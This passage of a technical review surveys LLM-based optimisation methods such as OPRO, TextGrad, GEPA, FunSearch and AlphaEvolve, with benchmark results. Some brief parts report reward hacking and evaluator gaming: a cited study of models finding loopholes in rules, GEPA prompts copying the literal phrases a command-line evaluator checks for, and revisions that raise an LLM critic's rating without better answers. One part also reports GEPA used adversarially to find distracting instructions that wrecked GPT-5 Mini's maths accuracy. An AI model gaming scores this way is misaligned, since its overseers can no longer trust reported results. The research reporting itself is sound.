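Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute LMEA's lead over OPRO to crossover and mutation, because OPRO did worse in every larger test, with a gap of 26.3% against LMEA's 3.9% at 20 scattered cities. But LMEA also had the rising temperature in that comparison. Without it, LMEA's gap was 11.8%, so the temperature rule accounts for a good part of the lead. OPRO's result is also puzzling, because Yang and colleagues had reported a gap of only 4.4% for it with GPT-3.5 at 20 cities, about what LMEA achieved. The instances and the number of answers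 per step differed, but the evidence for crossover's advantage comes from a comparison with a version of OPRO that did much worse than the original.

On prompts, however, Yang and colleagues found that OPRO improved GSM8K accuracy while EvoPrompt, which asks an LLM to cross and mutate two existing instructions, lowered it. They attributed this to the lack of example problems in EvoPrompt's prompts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of crossover either.

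### The same loop with weaker models

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K search with smaller open models, using the same model as proposer and answerer. It compared the result with "Let's think step by step", alone and with two worked examples.

| Model | Step by step | With two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
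| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO helped the strongest model and hurt three of the four smaller ones. In the published example from the regression task, LLaMA-2-13B replied that it had tried gradient descent without success and asked the user for help instead of proposing a pair of values.

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr conclude that small models can't optimise their own prompts. Their table supports this only loosely, since the smallest model gained more than five points and the 70B model lost eleven. Both searches ended on the same sentence, "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school maths. The results show more clearly that the method depended heavily on how a person worded the proposer's prompt. Across four wordings, LLaMA-2-13B's final accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. With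 Gemini-Pro, OPRO used about 267,000 tokens and took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for running the standard instruction.

*Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* addresses that dependence with EXPO, a method that also optimises the prompt given to the model proposing solutions. EXPO clearly outperformed OPRO on travelling-salesman problems with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Tests with models from 2025 and 2026

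Recent papers still describe direct prompting as limited to small problems. *DRAGON* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for routing problems at about 30 cities, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey that shares OPRO's title, gives a limit of about 20 variables. Both rely largely on the early experiments described above, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

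For larger routing problems, researchers have mostly stopped asking LLMs to propose a whole route from a list of scored attempts. DRAGON starts with a route built by a fast heuristic, then uses an LLM to pick a stretch that looks improvable and reorder only that stretch. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) presents an LLM that writes the route directly, with an average gap of 2.7% on five standard instances of fewer than 100 cities. Writing the route directly is closer to what Millidge calls amortised optimisation than to search.

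*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on problems with numerical variables. The models received only the bounds of the search space and the history of scored proposals, with a budget of 50 trials. Averaged over the three, the LLM beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 invented two-variable functions, but on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems. On a standard benchmark, it beat CMA-ES on 26 of 48 problems with two variables and 13 of 48 with five.

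Redko and colleagues attribute the losses to greedy search. In a separate test they gave each model ten random points, and its next proposal was always closer to the best point than to the most recent one. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimisers didn't change this. The models also took much straighter paths than CMA-ES. By this explanation, the LLM wins on the invented functions because those functions have many low points, and going downhill from anywhere finds a decent one. The explanation doesn't fit the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, very well, because it won 89 of those 100 problems while covering 71% of the search space, compared with 45% for CMA-ES.

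Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, tested three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on five classic test functions with 120 evaluations each. The models recognised the functions, which appear in many textbooks. On the original versions of two of them, Ackley and Rastrigin, Opus 5 hit the exact optimum, which lies at the centre of the search space. Hu and colleagues therefore also made disguised versions by shuffling, flipping and stretching the axes and rescaling the scores.

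Each model ran in two setups. In the first, which is close to OPRO, every step starts with a fresh prompt that contains only the earlier points and their scores. In the second, the model stays in a single conversation and can reread its earlier reasoning. The table gives the average distance from the best possible score on the disguised functions, with one proposal per step, so lower is better.

| Function (variables) | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | Opus 5, fresh prompts | Opus 5, one conversation |
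|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | 0.45 | 0.0012 | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | 1.27 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 0.024 |
| Ackley (5) | 18.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 0.35 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 39.4 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 |

A frontier model of July 2026 did worse than Bayesian optimisation on all five functions, and worse than random search on one, when each step used a fresh prompt with only a sorted list of scored attempts. The same model beat Bayesian optimisation on all five when the search ran in a single conversation. The difference is large, though these are averages of only five runs, some with a wide spread. A model seems to search much better when it can keep its guesses about the shape of the function than when it sees only a sorted list of scores. Redko and colleagues also gave their models only the history at each step, which may explain part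 of their negative result.

The lead in the last column is fragile, though. When the model had to propose four points at a time, Bayesian optimisation won on three of the five disguised functions. The models could also still recognise simple functions such as Branin from their shape, despite the disguise.

Hu and colleagues then moved to molecules, which chemists can write as short strings of text. The benchmark has 23 scoring programs, and the model got 210 evaluations for each, starting from ten random molecules. The ten best molecules that Opus 5 found averaged 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1. GenMol, a model trained specifically on molecules, averaged 0.590, and ExLLM, which puts an LLM inside a more elaborate loop, reached 0.738. Fresh prompts lowered Opus 5's scores much less here than on the numerical functions, probably because its training included a great deal of chemistry, which gives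 it a useful prior. But some of the tasks reward similarity to a known drug, and the experimenters did not disguise those tasks. A model that guesses the drug from the scores could reproduce its structure from memory.

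## Revising a solution from written feedback

OPRO gives the model a score for each earlier attempt but no explanation. Most evaluators produce more information than the score they return. A program that checks a packing of circles has to find an overlap before it can return 0, and a compiler prints an error message before the test counts as failed. The methods in this section give the model this information as text, along with the score.

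### What a reason adds to a score

A score of 0 for a packing of 26 circles shows that at least one of the 429 conditions fails, but not which one. A message that circles 4 and 17 overlap by 0.01 identifies one pair out of 325, which is about 8 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for "valid" or "invalid". It also gives the distance the two circles have to move apart. With only the score, the model would have to keep moving circles until the score was no longer 0.

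Knowing why a solution failed helps even more when the solution has several parts. For example, a system might answer questions by searching an encyclopaedia twice, with an LLM writing the second query from a summary of the first search's results. Asked how many people lived in the Madeira archipelago in 2011, the system gives the population of a single parish. The score is 0 whichever step went wrong. The *execution trace*, a record of the run, might show that the second query merely repeated the question, so the prompt for that step needs changing.

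Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that LLMs can learn a lot from traces of a system's run, because these traces consist of text: instructions, the model's reasoning, tool outputs and error messages. In preliminary tests on code for AMD's AI chips, the researchers used compiler errors as search queries to find the relevant passages of the manual.

The extra information in written feedback is only useful if it is correct. A compiler's message reports what happened, but a critique is often another LLM's guess about why the score is low.

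### Criticism passed backwards

*TextGrad* (2024) is modelled on backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a neural network trains. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, calculating how much each earlier quantity contributed to it. TextGrad works backwards from the end of a chain of LLM calls, using written criticism instead of numbers. It prompts an LLM to criticise each input in turn, given what that input produced and the criticism collected so far.

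In the encyclopaedia example, the first criticism might be that the answer gives a parish's population instead of the archipelago's. That leads to a criticism of the second query, which should have named the archipelago, and then to advice that the prompt should include an instruction to search for the wider region when the summary covers only part of it. A final call rewrites the prompt to include this instruction.

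*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) introduces OptoPrime, an LLM-based optimiser that receives a workflow's execution trace and feedback on its final output. OptoPrime then updates the parts of the workflow that the user has marked as adjustable. The workflow can include ordinary code, which has no gradient in the usual sense.

### How far the comparison with gradients goes

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain and test the analogy between written feedback and gradients. In their notation, θ is the prompt, ŷ is the model's answer, and L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

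| Gradient descent | Version in words |
|---|---|
| The loss L, a number | A text with the question, the model's answer and the correct answer |
| ∂L/∂ŷ | An LLM's reply when asked how the answer should change |
| ∂L/∂θ, from the chain rule | An LLM's reply when asked how the prompt should change to produce that better answer |
| The step θ − η ∂L/∂θ | An LLM's rewrite of the prompt |
| The sum of several gradients | Several criticisms pasted together |

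A true gradient comes with a guarantee. For a small step size η, the new loss is approximately

L(θ) − η‖∂L/∂θ‖²

so a small enough step always reduces the loss unless the gradient is zero. The version in words has no η. Nobody can ask for a hundredth of an edit, and a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour more than a page of advice. Nor does anyone calculate the criticism from the loss, so following it may lower the score.

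Melcer and colleagues ran their tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, using three sets of problems: graduate-level science questions, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run revised the prompt ten times, using three training questions each time. The optimised prompts beat the starting prompt on all three sets. But when the researchers replaced the training answers with wrong ones, accuracy on new questions did not fall significantly on any set. Real gradient descent would have fitted the model to the wrong answers. The prompts also fitted the 30 training questions no better after a hundred revisions than after ten.

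The null result on wrong answers needs some caution because the test, with 30 runs per setting, had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could have missed a moderate one. The researchers' explanation is plausible, though. Most of the edits gave general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit, and a wrong answer key leads to much the same advice as a correct one.

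Feedback from training runs still helped on the puzzles and the arithmetic, where revisions based on it beat a plain request to improve the prompt. On the science questions, the difference was not significant. The backward chain itself mattered less. It beat a single request to rewrite the prompt using the results only on the puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without being tested first.

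One obvious fix is to check the criticism before using it, and the other is to test the edit. TextGrad doesn't check the criticism. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a majority vote among several LLM answers at the point where TextGrad computes its loss, and reports a rise from 68.2% to 70.4%.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) discards any edit that fails to raise the score on the examples that prompted it. It optimises systems made of one or more LLM calls, each with its own prompt, and leaves the models' weights alone. A candidate is a complete set of prompts. GEPA first divides the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting candidate on the whole selection set. It then repeats these steps:

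1. Pick an earlier candidate to revise, and one of its prompts. The prompts take turns.
2. Run the candidate on a few examples from the feedback set and record the traces, the scores and any text from the evaluator.
3. Show all this to an LLM, which works out what in the prompt led to the failures and successes, and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few examples. If the average score doesn't rise, throw the new version away.
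5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

GEPA's starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query, given the question and a summary. The final version adds that the first search already used the original question, and instructs the model not to paraphrase that question but to look for what is still missing. Its example is the Madeira archipelago, where the summary covers a small parish and the question asks about the wider region.

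Step 1 decides how widely GEPA explores. Always revising the candidate with the best average is pure exploitation, and in one of the published runs this rule found a single improvement and then spent the rest of the budget failing to refine it. GEPA instead looks at the examples one by one. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on a selection set of four examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
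|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

GEPA first selects the prompts that are best, or tied for best, on at least one example. A is best on examples 1 and 2 and ties with C on example 3, while B is best on example 4, so all three qualify. GEPA then removes C because A does at least as well on every example and better on two. The chance of being picked for revision is proportional to the number of examples on which a prompt is best or tied for best, so A has a 3/4 chance and B has 1/4. Keeping the two prompts with the highest average scores would have kept A and C and dropped B, the only prompt that solves example 4.

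Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two simpler ones on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for revising only the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the four best.

### Results against reinforcement learning and other prompt optimisers

The main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. MIPROv2, the other comparison in the table, uses Bayesian optimisation to search over instructions and worked examples. The figures are test scores in per cent for Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task, where a run is one execution of the system plus its evaluation.

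| Task | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
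| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and by 6 points on average. GRPO won on AIME-2025, but only by about two of the test's 30 problems.

The paper's headline claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" counts only the 678 runs that GEPA needed to reach its best prompt on IFBench. Over their full budgets, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs only scored candidates on the selection set. By the time GEPA found its best prompts, between 79 and 737 runs had produced written feedback. These counts are the better evidence that an optimiser learns more per run from written feedback than from a score.

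GRPO's results look weak on some tasks. After 24,000 runs it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues mainly trained a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when training all the model's weights. They also note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. The table shows that GEPA beats GRPO trained for 24,000 runs, but not what longer training would achieve.

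With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA was compared only with other prompt optimisers. It raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while TextGrad reached 59.1%, MIPROv2 58.7% and Trace 56.3%. GEPA+Merge, a variant that combines prompts from different lines of descent, reached 66.4%, but with Qwen3 8B it lowered the IFBench score to 28.2%, well below that of the starting prompt. Prompts that GEPA wrote with Qwen3 8B also worked with GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 62.0%.

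Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking instructions that made the model fail. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% once the prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

### Simpler search and weight training

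GEPA combines written feedback, repeated revision and a diverse pool of candidates. Studies from 2026 that remove these parts separately suggest that none of them is needed in every case.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a control method without feedback or revision. It repeatedly shows an LLM a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores it and keeps the best one so far, which amounts to best-of-n sampling for prompts. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, it tied with GEPA at an average of 61.1%, using less than half as many runs. GEPA's gain over the starting prompts also replicated, at 10.9 points.

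The tie is less certain than it sounds, because each result comes from a single trial and Chen gave the control 7,068 runs on HoVer after it had done badly with 620. With the earlier HoVer result, the control's average would be 59.6%. Results also varied by task. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by almost 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the control led by 4 on PUPA and 5 on HoVer. Written feedback ought to help on HotpotQA, because a trace shows which search went wrong. But when Chen gave the control six times as many runs on that task, GEPA's lead shrank to 1.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini. With Qwen3 8B, the extra runs didn't help the control.

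Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, kept the feedback but replaced the pool of prompts with a single prompt, which a teacher model repeatedly revises after reading the runs. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 to write the edits, also dropped the example-by-example selection after finding that it made little difference. In the original GEPA experiments, where selection doubled the gain, Qwen3 8B wrote its own edits. A diverse pool may mainly compensate for a weak reviser, which would make it less useful as models improve.

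GEPA is still a common baseline. *SPLICE* (2026) lists it as the strongest published competing method on four of seven benchmarks. *PrefPO* reports that its method, which needs only a starting prompt and written criteria, matches or beats GEPA, MIPRO and TextGrad on six of nine reasoning tasks.

Other studies favour changing the weights. Chang and Chen found that GRPO did better than prompt revision on some interactive games. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies how models find loopholes in social rules. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that reinforcement learning did better in that study than methods that leave the weights unchanged. Wahi adds that the study's widely cited 25-fold gap comes from one example about social-media engagement and is not a general measure of the two approaches.

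These results can all be true because the set-ups differ in what the model has to learn and what feedback it gets. On HotpotQA, much of what the model lacked could be written as a short rule, such as searching for what the first query missed. Skill at a game may be harder to write down. In the loophole study, a high score means that the model has found a way around the rules, which doesn't necessarily make it a better problem-solver. The teacher in Chang and Chen's method can also be much stronger than the model it instructs, whereas GEPA's runs with Qwen3 8B used that model throughout.

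Wahi separates three possible causes of such differences: which behaviours a method can produce at all, how efficiently it finds them, and how much information the feedback contains. GEPA and GRPO differ in all three. GEPA edits text using written feedback, while GRPO changes weights using only numerical feedback, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Comparing GEPA with MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, comes closer. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 gained 4.1 points when it searched over instructions alone, against GEPA's 12.2, although the two also search differently.

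The approaches can also be combined. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to revise prompts from traces. Given the same starting prompts on a set of puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol improved the score by 2.8 points with one revision and Claude Opus 5 improved it by 2.0, while the trained model improved it by more than either.

### When written feedback fails

The critic can misdiagnose the error. Melcer and colleagues describe one such case from a run on the liar puzzles in which an LLM critic judged the answers. The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The critic replied that all three were telling the truth, which was wrong because one character's status could not be determined. This feedback led to the conclusion, in the next step, that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the rewritten prompt told the model never to accept "unknown"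 prematurely.

The false advice raised accuracy because the model answered "Unknown" far too often, and that is rarely the right answer in this test. Feedback based on the true answers produced more accurate and milder advice, such as to try several approaches first, but the model often still gave up early. Testing the edit would not have exposed the mistake, since the score went up. With an LLM critic, prompt revisions can also raise the critic's rating without improving the answers.

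The edit can also fit the examples at hand instead of the task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on an agent that carries out jobs on the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the added text was lessons for individual named tasks, with exact file paths and step-by-step fixes, including the literal phrases that the evaluator looks for in one program's output. Such lessons can raise the score on those tasks but are of little use on others. Chen also found that GEPA's 6,074-character prompt for PUPA included exceptions taken from particular training runs and scored 4 points below a prompt a quarter as long.

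This seems to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' finding that a hundred revisions did not overfit. The difference is probably due to the content of the feedback. A critique of a logic puzzle contains little beyond general advice, whereas a command-line trace is full of file names and error strings that a model can copy. Which feedback the reviser receives also matters. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses it adaptively, and on a dialogue task it beat standard GEPA by 5.2 points on unfamiliar services with half the budget. In two further studies of that task, however, its lead narrowed as the budget grew.

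An average score can hide the damage a revision does. If a revision fixes ten examples and breaks eight, the total rises by two, but the broken eight may include cases that matter more. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends reporting both the number of examples fixed and the number broken. Its own method also shows the optimiser which examples the last edit fixed, which it broke, and which sections of the prompt changed.

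## Rewriting programs that are scored by running them

When the candidates are programs, the evaluator can run each one and measure what it produces. A prompt's score, by contrast, depends on the model it is given to and can change from one run to the next. Most of the best-known results of LLM-based search, including those on the 26 circles, come from searching over programs.

### A function instead of a list

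FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, searches for a short function that builds a solution rather than for the solution itself. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) and tested it on the *cap-set problem*. In n dimensions, the points in this problem are lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their entries in every position are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the goal is to make it as large as possible. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

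In FunSearch, the LLM writes only a *priority function*, which assigns a number to every point. A fixed program then builds the cap set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line, so the result is valid even if the function is useless. If the LLM wrote the set directly, it would have to print hundreds of points, and one mistake could create a line.

If the function gives every point the same number and ties go to the point that comes first in dictionary order, the program collects exactly the points without a 2. Any point with a 2 completes a line with two points already collected, one with each 2 replaced by 0 and the other with each 2 replaced by 1. In eight dimensions the resulting set has 2⁸ = 256 points, while FunSearch's best function produces a set of 512.

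A few lines of code can describe a huge set only if the set is very regular. One of FunSearch's constructions for a related problem has 237,984 members, and the program that generates it is a few lines long. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest that this helps the search avoid local optima, because many different programs can generate the same elegant object, while a messy local optimum may not correspond to any simple program. The argument depends on the best solutions being regular, which they often are in combinatorics but not everywhere.

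### What FunSearch found

FunSearch starts from a trivial function. Each prompt contains two earlier functions, the worse one first, and the LLM writes the next version. The evaluator runs the new function, then stores it with its scores unless the function crashed, ran out of time or produced invalid output.

FunSearch divides its stored programs among separate *islands*, populations that evolve independently. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every test input, and picks group i with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the group's score. T falls steadily as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between exploration and exploitation. Within a group, FunSearch is more likely to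 pick shorter programs.

The experiments used Codey, a fast code-writing model from 2023, and about a million samples. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which was larger than any previously known.

FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has cₙ points, its *capacity* C is the upper limit of the nth root of cₙ. The 512 points show only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, which is below the earlier record of 2.2180. Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch wrote a function for these that raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the code and noticed that it divided the 12 coordinates into four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any one group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search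 to sets with this kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202. Most of the gain therefore came after people had understood the program, which they could hardly have done with a list of vectors. The best known upper bound on C is still 2.756.

The other main test was *online bin packing*, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The LLM wrote a function that ranks the bins for each new item. The usual rules of thumb are *first fit*, which takes the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which takes the fullest bin that still has room. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound on the number needed, as a percentage of that bound.

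| Method | OR1 (smallest) | OR4 (largest) | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The discovered rule puts an item in the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise, it chooses a bin that will have more space left. This avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. For the OR columns, FunSearch trained only on OR1-sized instances, so its larger lead on OR4 is good evidence that the rule generalises. The comparison still favours FunSearch somewhat, because it could adapt its rule to each type of data, while first fit and best fit are fixed.

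### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic design but lets the LLM change much more of the program. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison from the original white paper:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| LLM samples | Millions | Thousands |
| One evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can take hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
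| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, context and feedback |
| Stronger LLMs | No benefit | Benefit |

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which is often naive, and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick a parent from the population of programs, favouring high scores.
2. Show it to an LLM, along with the problem description and any advice from the user, and ask for a modified version.
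3. Run the new program within a time limit and compute its score.
4. Add the program to the population if it works and scores well enough.

Choosing only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill the population with near-copies of one program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve counters this with separate subpopulations (islands) or with *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps good ones of each kind. Record-setting runs can't show whether these methods find more than independent sampling with the same budget.

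*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports about ten AlphaEvolve runs for each of three open problems. A typical run lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Bérczi is a mathematician outside Google who had early access to the system.

Bérczi also uses the problem of packing equal circles into a square to show how an evaluator can make a problem easier to search. The candidate lists only the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius that fits. This is the smaller of the shortest distance from any centre to a wall and half the shortest distance between two centres. With centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the walls limit the radius to 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) raises it to 0.283, and the limit is then the distance between the centres. Any list of points inside the square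 is valid, so the search never has to repair an overlap.

### Programs that search and programs that generalise

Calling an LLM takes far more computation than moving a circle or adding an edge to a graph, so a local search can try thousands or millions of times more candidates with the same compute. For problems with a fast evaluator, Georgiev and colleagues therefore use what they call *search mode*, in which the LLM writes a search heuristic rather than a program that prints one construction. The heuristic runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may test millions of constructions. Its score is that of the best construction it finds.

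Each new heuristic starts from the best construction so far, so AlphaEvolve evolves programs that improve an existing solution. Successful heuristics tend to make large, exploratory changes early in a run and fine adjustments later. Several heuristics applied in sequence often produce the final construction, which makes the process hard to interpret. Search mode also loses the preference for simple objects, because a short search program can find a very irregular one.

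*Generaliser mode* keeps that preference. Here the program must produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its results over many sizes. The most striking example concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The setting is a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. AlphaEvolve found a general formula for such sets when p is one more than a multiple of 4. They have at most this many points:

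p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 13, the formula gives a set of 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. It improves only the smaller terms of the best earlier result, but it holds for infinitely many primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote proofs for the sizes of such sets. AlphaProof, another Google system, put one of the proofs into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

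AlphaEvolve's generaliser mode, which searches for programs that generalise, worked better when the researchers showed the system its earlier solutions only for small n. Having less information seems to have encouraged simpler ideas.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They also report its failures, including those on problems they tried only briefly. The table shows a few results of each kind.

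| Problem | Better is | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation constant | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after seeing expert code |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| An uncertainty principle | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality | Higher | 1.5675 (proven optimum) | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |

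In probability terms, the autocorrelation problem is to choose a distribution on an interval of length 1/2 so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a probability density with the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. Mathematicians once conjectured that the minimum was π/2, about 1.571, but a distribution made of only ten flat steps has a lower peak. AlphaEvolve's distributions are highly irregular, so a search for elegant formulas would probably have missed them. Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

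A *difference base* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, which here is 16/6, or 2.667. The previous record low, 2.6571, came from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve beat it only after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets, so they share credit for the new record.

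Some of the rediscoveries provide little evidence about how well the search works. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where a bell curve is known to be optimal, the system proposed a bell curve immediately or within two steps, evidently because the LLM recognised the problem. For the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, the LLM did not seem to connect the problem with the literature, and the system fell short of a known optimum. This contrast suggests that success on famous problems owed much to the model's prior knowledge, although the Hardy–Littlewood optimum is also a much less natural guess than a bell curve.

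In several results, it is also hard to separate the system's contribution from that of the people around it. On another autocorrelation problem, where higher is better, a quick experiment raised the best value from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with gradient methods. Georgiev and colleagues responded with a longer run, in which AlphaEvolve also used gradient methods and reached 0.961.

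### Compute, model choice and expert hints

Georgiev and colleagues used the first autocorrelation problem to test what affects the search, because its evaluator is fast. They tried from 2 to 20 parallel threads and averaged the results of 10 to 100 runs per setting. Runs with more threads beat the previous record sooner but used more LLM calls in total. The threads share their best constructions, but each makes its own calls, so doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of calls.

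The researchers also compared an expensive LLM with one priced about 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it would cost 7% to 13% as much if the calls were equally long. The cheapest way to beat the record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. The cheap model did not keep this advantage on harder problems. On the Nikodym sets described below, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper one, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

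Advice from the user could matter more than either. A *Nikodym set* lies in a grid of q × q points whose coordinates come from a number system with q elements. Every point of the grid must have a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is again to make the set as small as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment, telling it that the better size was possible but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later matched the known size.

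For q = 101² = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000, while q log q is about 94,000. Both experiments used the same score, so the proposals must have limited the search. But the hint may have done more than set a target. When q is a square, the number system contains a smaller one with √q elements, and an exponent of 3/2 might lead a model trained on the literature towards constructions that use this smaller system.

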